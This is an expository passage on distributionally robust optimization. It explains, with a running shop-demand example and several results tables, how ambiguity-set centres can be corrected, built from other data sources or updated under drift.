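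4. The forecast's 0.967 quantile is 137.

The map therefore moves 117 to 137, and the shop orders 137. Doing the same at every level moves the whole centre. Zhou and colleagues prove that this map has the smallest average squared movement of all the maps that turn the forecast into the true distribution.

In practice the shop has to estimate $G_c$ from held-out days with similar contexts, so it faces the same difficulty as with similarity weighting. A forecast of 26°C would still have no comparable held-out days. Zhou and colleagues analyse one local estimator whose error bound, when the forecast's errors change smoothly with the context, shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/(D+2)}$, the same rate as for similarity weighting.

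The coverage theorem of Zhou and colleagues assumes that demand lies in a bounded range and that the held-out days are independent of each other and of the data used to fit the forecast. If, with the required probability, the estimate of $G_c$ is within $r$ of the truth at every level, a sufficient radius is the width of the demand range times the sum of $r$ and a simulation error. With a range of width 200 and $r=0.05$, the $r$ term contributes 10 to the radius. Representing the forecast by 1,000 random scenarios adds 9.4 at 95% confidence, while using 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles adds 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest a bootstrap estimate of $r$ but note that it does not by itself guarantee coverage.

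### Moving the ground cost with the centre

Diagnostic transport applies $T$ to every distribution in the ball, not just the centre, so the transport cost from $y$ to $y'$ becomes the distance between $T^{-1}(y)$ and $T^{-1}(y')$.

For a uniform shift this makes no difference. The map adds 20 to every demand, so distances stay the same and the whole benefit comes from the new centre. If instead the forecast has the right mean but half the true standard deviation, 20 instead of 40, the map doubles every distance from the mean, and moving demand by 10 counts as moving it by only 5. For the shop with no upper limit on demand, a ball of radius 5 then adds 40 to the certificate instead of 20. If the forecast's standard deviation were twice the true one, the ball would add 10. In both cases the shop orders the same quantity as it would with the ordinary transport cost around the corrected centre.

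The new ground cost can change the order quantity when demand is bounded. On a fixed interval, a map cannot shorten some distances without stretching others. Zhou and colleagues show that if the map compresses demand above the order quantity, where shortages occur, the transported ball can have a lower certificate than an ordinary ball with the same centre and radius.

In their example, a buyer pays 1 per unit ordered and 20 per unit short, and demand lies between 0 and 1. Both balls are centred at a demand of exactly 0.8 and have a radius of 0.015. With the ordinary transport cost, the best order is the maximum, 1, and the certificate is 1. The transported cost of moving demand from 0.8 to 1 is 0.5 instead of 0.2, so the worst-case distribution can put less mass at 1. The best order is then 0.9, and the certificate falls to 0.96. The lower certificate does not show that the buyer would go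 on to pay less.

Zhou and colleagues separate the effect of correcting the centre from the effect of the ground cost. Refitting the same model family cannot reduce the error due to misspecification, but the diagnostic correction can. An ordinary ball around the corrected centre also benefits from this correction, so only the remaining difference between the two corrected balls comes from the ground cost.

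### Four kinds of forecasting error

Their experiments compare five methods designed to separate these effects.

| Method | Centre | Ground cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Original forecast | Ordinary |
| Refitted model | Same model family, fitted to old and new data | Ordinary |
| Corrected forecast alone | Forecast moved by $T$ | No ball |
| Centre-only correction | Forecast moved by $T$ | Ordinary |
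| Diagnostic transport | Forecast moved by $T$ | Transported |

The synthetic tests use the same costs as the example, so the best order is the 0.95 quantile of demand. The base model is a normal distribution with constant variance, fitted to 1,000 observations. Between 100 and 6,400 further observations are available to correct or refit it, and each test is repeated 100 times. Demand differs from the base model in a different way in each of the four tests. It has a shifted mean in the first, a variance that rises near the context of interest in the second, a skewed distribution in the third, and a rare group of high values in the fourth.

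Zhou and colleagues report regret as graphs. The regret of diagnostic transport generally fell as held-out data accumulated. Refitting eventually caught up when only the mean had shifted, but not in the other three tests, where the corrected methods had lower regret. The advantage of diagnostic transport over centre-only correction was largest in the test with rare high demands.

Refitting was at a disadvantage in the first test because it pooled the old and new data. The old mean was 0.42 and the new mean was 0.57. The pooled mean is only about 0.43 with 100 new observations, and it rises to 0.55 with 6,400. A model fitted only to the new data would have been a stronger competitor.

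In the test with rare high demands, 92% of demand is around 0.33 and 8% is around 0.84. The best order is about 0.83, with an expected cost of 0.86. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has its 0.95 quantile at about 0.63, in the gap between the two groups, and that order costs 0.97. In this problem, every radius of an ordinary ball around this normal distribution either leaves the order at 0.63 or, if the radius is large enough, raises it to 1, which costs 1.

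Correcting the centre moves the order towards 0.83, but an ordinary ball around the corrected centre still gives only that order or the maximum. The transported cost allows intermediate orders, which probably explains much of its advantage here. The size of the gain from geometry may therefore depend on the ordinary ball's restriction to two orders, which need not occur with other losses.

All the methods with a ball also used data that few users would have. Zhou and colleagues chose each radius using 500 additional outcomes from exactly the context in which the decision was made. A shop with 500 such days could use those outcomes directly as an empirical centre, but the experiment did not include that option.

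### Planning for power outages

The second experiment uses outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis. The planner chooses how many hours of outage to prepare for. Each hour prepared costs 0.1, and each hour of outage beyond that costs 1. The fixed model is a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution for positive quantities) whose mean depends on weather, infrastructure, season and location. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to data from 2014–2016, then evaluated monthly decisions from January 2017 to August 2024 on 5,046 outages at six substations. They weighted these outages to represent a larger set of records.

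Here, unlike in the rest of the comparison, regret means the extra cost relative to a planner who knows each outage's duration in advance. If the planner prepares for 4 hours and the outage lasts 10, the cost is 6.4 instead of 1, and the regret is 5.4. Even a perfect probability forecast would leave some of this regret.

Decisions based on the fixed model became increasingly conservative over the years. Monthly refitting reduced this problem but remained sensitive to changes over time. The three corrected methods had much lower and steadier regret over most of the period, both for all outages and for severe ones (longer than about 6.7 hours). Diagnostic transport generally did at least as well as the other two, centre-only correction and the corrected forecast without a ball. The corrected forecast alone achieved most of the improvement, so the better centre contributed more than the new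 geometry.

The comparison with the uncorrected models also reflects a difference in radius. The fixed and refitted models started with radii that were larger by the average distance that the correction moved their forecasts. All the methods with a ball then adjusted their radii using the previous 12 months. The two corrected balls started with the same radius, so the comparison between them is not confounded by starting radius.

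The coverage theorem does not apply to this experiment because the 2016 data served both to fit the base model and to estimate its errors, which breaks the independence assumption. The solver also searched only a finite grid of outage durations, so its certificate could be lower than the true worst case.

### A conditional model outside its training range

Guo tests a more flexible conditional centre and gets a much less favourable result. The model is a normalising flow that produces a different distribution for each context. Guo compares it with an empirical centre that ignores context, and sets each centre's radius by split conformal calibration with a 95% target. The 4,000 test tasks fall into four equal groups. One has contexts within the range the model was trained on (interpolation), two have contexts below or above that range, and in the last the model is deliberately misspecified.

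| Centre | Interpolation | Unseen low contexts | Unseen high contexts | Misspecified | All tasks | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, ignoring context | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 88.8% | 0.00216 |
| Conditional flow | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 70.3% | 0.00237 |
| Conditional flow with safety margin | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 33.2% | 81.4% | 0.00238 |

The percentages give the share of tasks in which the ball appeared to contain the target. The flow was 18.5 points behind the empirical centre overall, and about two-thirds of that difference came from the misspecified tasks. The flow's average regret was also about 10% higher, but that average covers all four groups, so it does not show whether the flow led to better decisions under interpolation.

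The percentages are approximate coverage rates. Calculating Wasserstein distances in several dimensions takes a lot of computation, so Guo uses 64 points from each distribution and a Sinkhorn approximation, which solves a smoothed version of the transport problem. In a related portfolio experiment, the calculation met its strict convergence criterion for both centres in only 52% of tasks. Guo also compared the approximation with exact transport between sampled points in 12 cases, and the ten that converged had an average error of about 25%. The approximation alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 19.4% against 68.9%, but small differences such as 94.7% against 95.3% mean little.

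Interpolation probably succeeded because the flow had been trained on similar contexts and made errors similar to those in the calibration tasks. Outside the training range, the flow extrapolates the learned relationship without data to check it. Its errors can grow, but the conformal adjustment is still based on its errors in familiar contexts. The conformal guarantee does not apply because a task from an unseen region is not exchangeable with the calibration tasks. The empirical centre does not use the learned relationship, so it is unaffected when that relationship fails. It still lost coverage in the misspecified group, though far less than the flow did.

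The safety margin restored coverage in both unseen regions but raised it to only 33.2% in the misspecified group. Under interpolation, where the flow was already close to its target, coverage with the margin was 99.1%.

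## Centres that use data from another source

A shop preparing for summer may have hundreds of winter records but only a few from summer. A shop opening a second branch may have many records from its first branch but only weather data for the new location. In both cases, the plentiful records come from a distribution other than the target, and the target data are too few or incomplete to serve as a centre on their own.

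### Weighting two sample means

Suppose the shop estimates mean summer demand by combining its two sample means, with weight $\alpha$ on summer and $1-\alpha$ on winter. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a September preprint, derive the best weight. Write $v_S$ and $v_T$ for the variances of the source and target sample means, $d$ for the gap between the true means and $D$ for the largest gap the shop considers possible. The mean squared error is

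$$(1-\alpha)^2(v_S+d^2)+\alpha^2 v_T,$$

because the winter mean contributes a bias as well as sampling error. The error is largest at $d=D$, and the weight that makes this largest error as small as possible is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{v_S+D^2}{v_T+v_S+D^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 20, 25 summer periods give $v_T=16$ and 400 winter periods give $v_S=1$. If the gap could be as large as $D=20$, the summer weight is 0.96 and the winter records have little effect. If the gap is at most $D=3$, the summer weight is 0.38. With 400 summer periods, the summer weight would be 0.91 even for $D=3$, so the winter records matter less as summer data accumulate.

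With $D=3$, a normal centre at the combined mean needs a 95% radius of about 4.6 instead of 7.8, and the certificate falls from 59 to about 46. The actual saving is much smaller because the order based on summer data alone is already good. Average regret falls from about 0.6 a day to at most 0.2. If the shop assumes $D=3$ but the gap is really 20, the combined mean is about 12 too low on average. The order then averages 125 instead of 137 and costs about 34 a day, compared with 28.6 if it uses the summer data alone.

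The records are a poor check on the assumed limit $D=3$, because the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of about 4.1. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar also convert $D$ into a KL radius for normal distributions. The radius of 0.5 in the earlier KL example corresponds to $D=20$, while $D=3$ corresponds to a radius of about 0.011.

Merging the records, unlike combining the means, produces a mixture of the source and target distributions. If the mixture puts weight $\alpha$ on the target, its type-1 Wasserstein distance from the target is $1-\alpha$ times the distance between source and target. If the shop merges its 400 winter and 25 summer periods and counts each period equally, the summer weight is only about 0.06. Apart from sampling error, the centre is about 19 from the summer distribution, hardly closer than a centre based on the winter records alone.

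### Reweighting source records to match the target's features

The new branch has no sales to average, but its weather records can still be used to adjust the centre. Of the shop's ten days, 40% were cool (8–12°C), 40% mild (14–16°C) and 20% hot (18–20°C). In the new town, the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. Importance weighting multiplies each record's weight by its group's share in the new town divided by that group's share at the shop, which is 0.25 for cool days, 1 for mild days and 2.5 for hot days. The reweighted centre gives probabilities of 0.075, 0.675 and 0.25 to demands of 80, 100 and 120, and the order rises from 100 to 120.

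This centre is right only if demand at a given temperature is the same in both towns, which is the covariate-shift assumption from the previous section. The shop cannot test this assumption without sales data from the new branch. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of day in the new town also occurs in the old records. If the old records contain no 26°C day, for example, reweighting them cannot show what demand would be at that temperature.

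Large weights also make the centre less stable. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar measure this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is about 6 for the ten reweighted days. The one day with demand 120 now has a quarter of the total weight, and the order of 120 depends on that day.

A ball around the reweighted centre can allow for these errors. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar describe a method by Awad and Atia that uses one such ball. It measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under two distributions. The method caps each weight at $B$, and both the radius and the resulting risk bound grow with $B$. In the shop's case, a cap below 2.5 would reduce the bound but give hot days too little weight.

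### Intersecting balls around several centres

A weighted centre is a compromise between the sources. The shop can instead put a separate ball around each source and protect only against the distributions that lie in all of them:

$$\mathcal P=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\{Q:D_k(Q,\hat P_k)\le r_k\}.$$

This construction doesn't require the shop to know how the distribution shifted, but each radius must be at least the distance from its source's centre to the target. Each additional ball also adds a chance of excluding the target.

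Taskesen and colleagues applied this idea to linear regression in 2021, with one region around the source's mean and covariance and another around the target's. Rychener and colleagues extended it to any number of transport-based balls, each centred on the data from a different source. The two-ball method of Wang, Chen and Wang for contextual problems, described in the previous section, has the same form, but both of its centres are estimated from one data set.

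Intersecting the two balls can lower the certificate. Suppose the shop knows the winter distribution exactly, and the mean of its 25 summer periods is 120. The winter ball has radius 20 and the summer ball has radius 7.8. In the summer ball alone, the worst case moves a little mass far upwards, which raises mean demand by 7.8 and the cost by $4\times7.8$, or about 31. But no distribution in the winter ball has a mean above 120, so in the intersection any upward movement has to be balanced by downward movement. The worst case then moves demand up by 3.9 and down by 3.9, which raises the cost by only $4\times3.9+1\times3.9$, or about 20.

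| Ambiguity set | Order | Certificate | Expected summer cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter ball, radius 20 | 117 | 108 | 45 |
| Summer ball, radius 7.8 | 137 | 59 | 28 |
| Ball around an equal mixture of the two centres, radius 13.9 | 129 | 87 | 30 |
| Ball around a normal distribution with mean 110, radius 17.8 | 127 | 99 | 32 |
| Intersection of the winter and summer balls | 137 | 48 | 28 |

The intersection has the lowest certificate, but it gives the same order as the summer ball alone. In this case the winter data tighten the guarantee without changing the decision.

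The mixture ball's radius is the average of the two radii, which is large enough for the ball to contain the whole intersection. Şen and colleagues prove this for any number of sources and a broad class of distances, so the worst case over the mixture ball is never lower than over the intersection. In this example, the worst case is also higher than over the summer ball alone, because the mixture ball includes many distributions near the winter centre that the summer data make implausible.

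The normal distribution with mean 110 is a Wasserstein barycentre, a distribution that minimises a weighted average of transport costs to the sources. Barycentres are hard to compute in general and need not be unique. For example, if one source always gives 0 and the other always gives 1, every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is an equally weighted type-1 barycentre. Şen and colleagues also cite an example by Rychener and colleagues in which the decision based on a barycentre jumps after a small change in the data, while the solution over an intersection of Wasserstein balls changes continuously.

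### Empty intersections

With a winter radius of 3, the two balls would not overlap, which would show that at least one radius is too small. A winter radius of 15 would also be too small, but the error would be harder to notice because the balls would overlap. The true summer distribution, which is 20 away from the winter one, would still lie outside the intersection.

With many sources and many uncertain quantities, even checking for overlap is difficult. Rychener and colleagues proved that deciding whether type-2 Wasserstein balls intersect is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Known exact methods also have to go through every combination of one record from each source. Three sources with 100 records each give a million combinations.

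Şen and colleagues replace the exact problem with an upper bound that is easier to compute. For a single product, with source weights $t_k$ that add up to 1, the bound for a given order $x$ is

$$\min_{a,A}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sup_{Q_k\in\mathcal P_k}\mathbb E_{Q_k}\big[t_k\ell(x,\xi)+a_k\xi+A_k\xi^2\big],\qquad \sum_k a_k=\sum_k A_k=0,$$

where $\mathcal P_k$ is the ball around source $k$. Each ball has its own worst-case distribution $Q_k$. If all the $Q_k$ were the same, the terms in $a_k$ and $A_k$ would cancel. When they differ, these terms act as prices that discourage differences in their means and second moments. The static version sets every $A_k$ to zero and therefore links only the means, while the affine version links both. With no correction terms at all, the bound is a weighted average of the separate worst-case costs.

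The intersection can be empty even when this bound is finite. The approximation detects an empty intersection only if no selection of one distribution from each ball has matching means or, in the affine version, matching first and second moments. The analyst can guarantee an overlap by picking any distribution and making every ball large enough to contain it. This does not guarantee coverage, because the target may be a different distribution.

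Increasing the radius of KL balls centred on empirical distributions may not make them intersect. If demand is continuous, two independent samples almost surely have no value in common, so the intersection is empty at any radius. Using fitted densities that cover the same range as centres avoids this problem.

### One ball at the source and one at the completed target

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar use intersecting balls when the target has features but no outcomes, and call their set doubly anchored. The first ball is centred at the source's joint distribution of features and outcomes. The second is centred at a distribution that combines the target's features with the source's distribution of outcomes given those features. In the branch example, this means the new town's weather with the old shop's demand at each temperature, so the second centre gives the same demand probabilities as importance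 weighting.

The method assumes that the true target lies in both balls. Unlike importance weighting, it does not require demand at a given temperature to be the same in both towns. Suppose that demand is 120 on 70% of hot days at the new branch, instead of 50%. The target is then at a KL divergence of 0.041 from the second centre and about 0.36 from the source, so the two radii must be at least that large. The shop can compute the 0.32 of the 0.36 that comes from the difference in weather. The remaining 0.041 depends on sales that have not happened, so Kepplinger and Vidyashankar treat it as a modelling assumption that the observed target sample can't verify.

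For a loss between 0 and $M$, they prove that the worst-case cost $\Psi(x)$ over the set satisfies

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,\xi)]\;\le\;\Psi(x)\;\le\;\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,\xi)]+M\left(\sqrt{\rho_T/2}+\sqrt{\delta/2}\right),$$

where $\rho_T$ is the radius of the second ball and $\delta$ is the target's actual KL divergence from its centre. The lower bound is ordinary coverage. The upper bound limits conservatism and does not depend on the source radius. It follows because a small KL divergence limits how much probability two distributions can assign differently, and the loss can differ by at most $M$ on that probability. An order of 120 never costs more than 40 in this example, so with both radii at their minimum its worst-case cost exceeds its true expected cost by at most about 11.5.

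| Ambiguity set | Order | Certificate | Expected cost at the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball around the source, radius 0.36 | 112 | 28 | 20 |
| Doubly-anchored set, radii 0.36 and 0.041 | 117 | 19 | 17 |
| Importance weighting alone | 120 | none | 14.5 |

Adding the second ball lowers both the certificate and the actual cost. Importance weighting without a ball does even better here because demand at the new branch turned out higher than the source records suggested. If demand had been 120 on only 30% of hot days, ordering 117 would have cost 17.7 and ordering 120 would have cost 18.5.

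The source ball has no effect on the second row, because at an order of 117 the worst case moves probability towards low demand, which brings it closer to the source. The source ball matters when the worst case moves probability in the opposite direction. For an order of 100, the worst case in the second ball puts more probability on busy hot days and has a divergence of about 0.45 from the source, so the source ball excludes it.

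Where both balls limit the worst case, its density is proportional to

$$e^{\ell/\nu}\,p_S^{\,1-\alpha}\,p_T^{\,\alpha}.$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the two centres, $\nu$ controls how much extra weight high losses get, and $\alpha$ reflects the balance between the two constraints. Without the loss term, this amounts to raising the importance weights to the power $\alpha$, so $\alpha=1$ gives the full importance weights and $\alpha=0$ weights the source records equally. At $\alpha=0.5$, the weights for cool, mild and hot days become 0.5, 1 and 1.58. The effective sample size rises from 6.0 to 8.4, the probability of a demand of 120 falls from 0.25 to 0.17, and the order returns to 100. The choice of $\alpha$ can therefore determine the order, but the shop has no target sales to test that choice on. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar suggest choosing $\alpha$ within the robust problem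 or reporting how the result changes with $\alpha$.

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar also consider the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum(\sqrt{q_i}-\sqrt{p_i})^2$. It stays finite if the new branch sometimes has a demand of 140, which the source never recorded, whereas the KL divergence from both centres would be infinite. Using KL at the source and Hellinger at the target reduces the effect of very large importance weights, though they still have no upper limit. They designed this combination for noisy target features and tested it on images with corrupted targets.

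The cost bounds above apply to exact centres, and centres estimated from samples need larger radii. The preprint's finite-sample theorems require bounded importance weights and cover a simpler method that uses the weights without the loss term, but not the robust decision itself. In regression, the weighted estimate converges to the source's average outcome for each set of features, so more sales records from the source and weather records from the target would never show that hot days are busier at the new branch.

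### Experiments with several sources

Şen and colleagues' November preprint compares intersections with single balls. In a portfolio problem with ten assets, each source supplied a small sample of returns from its own normal distribution. With ten records per source, the affine bound stayed within 14% of the exact worst-case value wherever the solver could compute that value. The bounds that used mixtures or averaged separate worst cases were 33–51% too high. With 20 sources, the affine bound was about 52% below the mixture and averaging bounds and 28% below the static bound. Each additional source removes distributions from the intersection, but an average over separate balls doesn't benefit in the same way. These figures measure how conservative the bounds were, not whether the portfolios earned more.

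The second experiment measured performance on new data. A coffee shop chooses how many small, regular and large cups to stock of one type of coffee. It has five weeks of accurate sales data for that type and 27 weeks for each of four other types. To imitate recording errors, Şen and colleagues multiplied each observation for the other types by four with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the type. This inflates recorded demand by 30% to 120% on average. They evaluated the stocking decisions on the remaining 22 weeks and repeated the experiment ten times for each target coffee. The table shows the average daily profit, with losses as negative numbers.

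| Method | Brazilian | Colombian | Ethiopian | Jamaican | Old Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around all records, equally weighted | −0.7 | −30.0 | −32.0 | −32.3 | −15.4 |
| Ball around a Gaussian barycentre | 10.1 | −1.8 | −5.5 | −7.4 | 1.3 |
| Ball around a mixture with weight 0.5 on the target | 37.0 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| Intersection, static approximation | 19.7 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
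| Intersection, affine approximation | 40.4 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 33.4 | 36.7 |

The affine approximation had the highest average daily profit for every coffee, but most of its advantage over equal weighting came from giving the target more weight. Equal weighting gives the five accurate weeks about 4% of the total weight. Raising this to 50%, still with a single ball, turned losses into profits and brought the average daily profit within 2 to 7 of the affine result. Şen and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages.

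The static approximation did worse than the weighted mixture. Its bound is tighter when the radii match, but here the radius was chosen separately for each method, so that result did not apply. Şen and colleagues suggest that the errors inflated the second moments much more than the means, and only the affine version links the second moments across sources.

All these methods used the corrupted histories. The comparison left out a decision based only on the five accurate weeks, so it doesn't show whether the other coffees' records helped. Şen and colleagues made the balls large enough to overlap and then adjusted the radii by cross-validation on the five target weeks, so the radii have no coverage guarantee.

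The task in the third experiment was to predict which credit card clients would default, using two noisy summaries of the same hidden records. One summary gave the means and second moments of the numerical features and the default label. The other was a histogram of the categorical features and the label. The radii had a firmer basis here because Şen and colleagues knew how much noise they had added. They could choose radii large enough for the two sets to cover the hidden moments and the hidden histogram with 95% confidence each, so their intersection covers the hidden data set with at least 90% confidence.

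They measured how far each method's prediction loss exceeded that of a network trained on the hidden records themselves, averaged over 50 simulations.

| Hidden records | Moments alone | Histogram alone | Average of separate worst cases | Intersection, affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| 6,000 | 32% | 35% | 36% | 18% |
| 18,000 | 24% | 8% | 26% | 6% |

The moment set does not constrain the categorical features, including the repayment history that best predicts default, so its error levels off at about 25%. The histogram set does not constrain the numerical features, and averaging the two worst cases keeps both weaknesses. Intersecting the sets constrains both kinds of features at once. The benefit of intersection was clearest here, where the two summaries described the same data and complemented each other. In the coffee experiment, where the sources described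 different products, the intersection improved much less on a well-weighted single centre.

### Using another source to change the ground cost

Outside data can also guide the shape of the ball while the centre stays at the target sample. Wang, Si and Liu (2026) take this approach in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, with a method they call READ. They assume that outside knowledge identifies a few combinations of features that carry most of the information about the outcome. READ penalises moving probability mass along those combinations more heavily.

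In their regression setting, the worst case can change the features but not the outcomes. Changing a day's temperature while keeping its demand fixed weakens the relationship between the two. If temperature predicted demand well at another branch, the shop can penalize such changes more heavily and so protect less against a breakdown of that relationship.

For linear regression with squared error, the robust problem reduces to

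$$\min_\beta\;\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt r\,g_*(\beta)\Big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ contains the regression coefficients, MSE is the mean squared error on the target sample and $r$ is the radius. The penalty $g_*$ depends on the ground cost. With two features and a squared cost of $100u_1^2+u_2^2$ for moving them by $u_1$ and $u_2$, the penalty is $\sqrt{\beta_1^2/100+\beta_2^2}$. A coefficient of 3 on the first feature then counts as only 0.3. With equal costs, a short target sample would cause the method to shrink that coefficient much more.

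If the relationship differs in the target population, raising its ground cost removes protection where the shop needs it. READ has a separate setting for each combination of features, so it can rely less on misleading combinations. An earlier conference version from 2025 handled a single source and gave only point estimates. The newer preprint adds confidence regions and proves that, for large samples, they are more likely than standard ones to contain the coefficients of future populations. This result assumes that the coefficients vary between populations mainly outside the chosen combinations. The target sample comes from only one population, so it can't be used to check this assumption.

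## Centres updated as conditions change

When a shop's demand drifts, each past period has its own distribution, and the shop has a single observation from each. Its records therefore come from many data sources, even if they were all made at one till. The target is the distribution of the next period, and the distributions of recent periods are usually closer to it than those of older ones.

### Windows and weights

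A sliding window gives equal weight to the last $w$ periods and drops everything older. Exponential smoothing gives the latest period a weight of $\alpha$ and multiplies the weight by $1-\alpha$ for each further period back, so the weights shrink with age but never reach zero. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025) propose triangular weights in *Don't Look Back in Anger*. These decrease linearly with age and reach zero at a chosen horizon.

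All three schemes in the table have an effective sample size of 12. The last two columns show how far the weighted mean still lags after demand jumps by 20.

| Scheme | Average age of the data | Lag 6 periods after the jump | Lag 12 periods after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 12 periods | 6.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Exponential, $\alpha=2/13$ | 6.5 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Triangular, horizon 16.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

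A window of length $w$ and exponential smoothing with $\alpha=2/(w+1)$ have the same effective sample size and average age, so a steady drift affects them equally. After a jump, smoothing reacts faster at first but takes longer to adjust fully. Triangular weights have a lower average age for the same effective sample size.

### The best window under steady drift

Suppose demand is normal with a known standard deviation of 20, and its mean moves by at most $v$ per period. The shop centres the ball on a normal distribution with the mean of the last $w$ periods. Sampling error in that mean is below $c/\sqrt w$ for 95% of samples, where $c=1.96\times20=39.2$. The observations are on average about $w/2$ periods old, so drift adds an error of up to about $vw/2$. A sufficient radius is therefore roughly

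$$r(w)=\frac{c}{\sqrt w}+\frac{vw}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{c}{2w^{3/2}}+\frac v2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\left(\frac cv\right)^{2/3}\quad\text{and}\quad r=\tfrac32\,c^{2/3}v^{1/3}.$$

With a drift of 1 unit per period, the best window is about 12 periods and the radius is about 17.3. Sampling error accounts for two-thirds of the radius and drift for the rest. The exact average age of the data is 6.5 periods rather than 6, but this radius still gives at least 95% coverage. When drift runs at full speed in one direction, only sampling error that adds to the drift error is likely to push the total past the radius.

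The window does not have to be chosen precisely, since a window of 6 periods requires a radius of about 19 and one of 24 requires about 20. If demand drifted eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the radius would double. At a drift of 39 units or more per period, the shop should use only the latest observation.

Delays in the data add directly to the radius. If sales records arrive ten periods late, the best window stays the same length, but every observation in it is ten periods older, so the radius rises to about 27.

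### A fixed centre under the same drift

To compare the moving window with a fixed centre, we assume the fixed centre's best case, in which the shop knew the demand distribution exactly when it set the centre. Mean demand then rises by 1 unit each period.

| Centre | Radius needed | Certificate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, after 5 periods | 5 | 48 | 29 |
| Fixed, after 20 periods | 20 | 108 | 45 |
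| Fixed, after 100 periods | 100 | 428 | 333 |
| Window of 12, at any time | 17.3 | 97 | 31 |

The fixed centre is better at first because it has no sampling error. The window gives the cheaper order from about the ninth period and needs the smaller radius from the eighteenth. After that the gap keeps growing, because the window's lag stays at 6.5 units while the fixed centre falls another unit behind each period.

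A single jump is less favourable to the window. Suppose demand is stable, then rises by 20 and stays there. Just after the jump, all 12 observations in the window predate it, and a ball of radius 17.3 contains the new distribution for only about a third of samples. Coverage returns to 95% eight periods after the jump. A ball of radius 20 around the exact old distribution would contain the new one throughout, but its order would keep costing 45 a day. The window's order costs about 47 a day just after the jump, 33 after six periods and 29 after twelve.

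If the shop knew the date of the jump, it could discard all earlier data. An order based only on the four periods since the jump costs about 31, compared with 37 for the window at that point. But the date is hard to infer from four observations. The difference between their mean and the mean of the previous 12 has a standard error of about 11.5, so a jump of 20 is only 1.7 standard errors.

Updating also makes the order less steady. Each new observation replaces one from 12 periods earlier, which moves the order by about 2.4 units (one standard deviation) even when the demand distribution has not changed.

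### Coverage without assuming a shape

The calculation above assumes normal demand. Keehan and colleagues prove a coverage bound that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. It requires demand to lie in a bounded range, observations in different periods to be independent, and the shop to know a limit on how far each past distribution is from the next one. For the type-1 distance,

$$\Pr\big[W(\hat P_w,P)\ge r\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2N}{B^2}\,(r-D-e_N)^2\Big)\qquad\text{for } r>D+e_N.$$

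Here $\hat P_w$ is the weighted empirical distribution, $N$ its effective sample size, $B$ the width of the range and $D$ the weighted average of the drift limits. The term $e_N$ bounds the average sampling error. It shrinks almost as fast as $N^{-1/2}$ for one or two products, but only as fast as $N^{-1/10}$ for ten products.

This generality requires a large radius. If demand lies between 0 and 200 and the shop uses a window of 12 periods, 95% coverage needs a radius of at least 77 even before adding $e_N$. Keehan and colleagues therefore use the theory mainly to choose the shape of the weights, and tune the radius and the assumed drift on past decisions. The coverage guarantee no longer holds with this tuning.

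For a steady drift limit and the type-1 distance, triangular weights give the strongest coverage under a simplified version of the bound. Over a wider range of cases, including steady drift under the type-2 distance, well-tuned triangular weights do at least as well as a window or smoothing and reach at least 98% of the best attainable value of the bound's objective. The advantage can be small in practice. In the shop's case, triangular weights with the same effective sample size reduce the radius by about 0.7. When the distance from past distributions grows much more slowly than their age, smoothing is the best of the three.

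The rates also resemble those in the normal example. For moderate drift, the bound gives a history length proportional to $v^{-2/3}$ and a radius proportional to $v^{1/3}$. Keehan and colleagues point out that Besbes, Gur and Zeevi found matching exponents in 2015 for an online method that restarts at regular intervals. The rate is worse with many products and very slow drift. For ten products, the radius bound shrinks only as $v^{1/15}$, so an eightfold reduction in drift lowers the bound by 13%, whereas it would halve the radius in the normal example.

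Intersecting a ball around each period's observation works badly because each period is a separate source with only one observation. Suppose demand is exactly 100 every day. A general-purpose radius for a single observation doesn't shrink as the shop records more days, so the intersection never closes in on 100. A weighted centre pools the observations before the shop draws the ball, so its radius can shrink.

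### Carrying old observations forward

The shop uses a window to discard old records because it doesn't know how conditions have changed since. If it does know, it can update the records instead. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019) do this in *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* for systems that follow a known equation of motion from a random starting point.

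In one example, a particle with an acceleration of 1 is at position 0 with velocity 2, so ten seconds later it will be at position 70 with velocity 12. The method collects observations from independent particles at different times, calculates where each particle will be and how fast it will be moving at the decision time, and uses these states as an empirical centre. When the equation of motion is exact, this centre is identical to the one the analyst would get by observing all the particles at the decision time, so old observations are as useful as new ones and the standard coverage guarantee for an empirical centre applies.

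More data still may not shrink the ball, because the motion can spread the particles out. The radius is proportional to the width of the region the particles can reach, divided by a power of the number of observations. That power is one-half for one uncertain quantity and the type-1 distance. When observations arrive at a steady rate, the radius therefore goes to zero only if the region's width grows more slowly than the square root of time.

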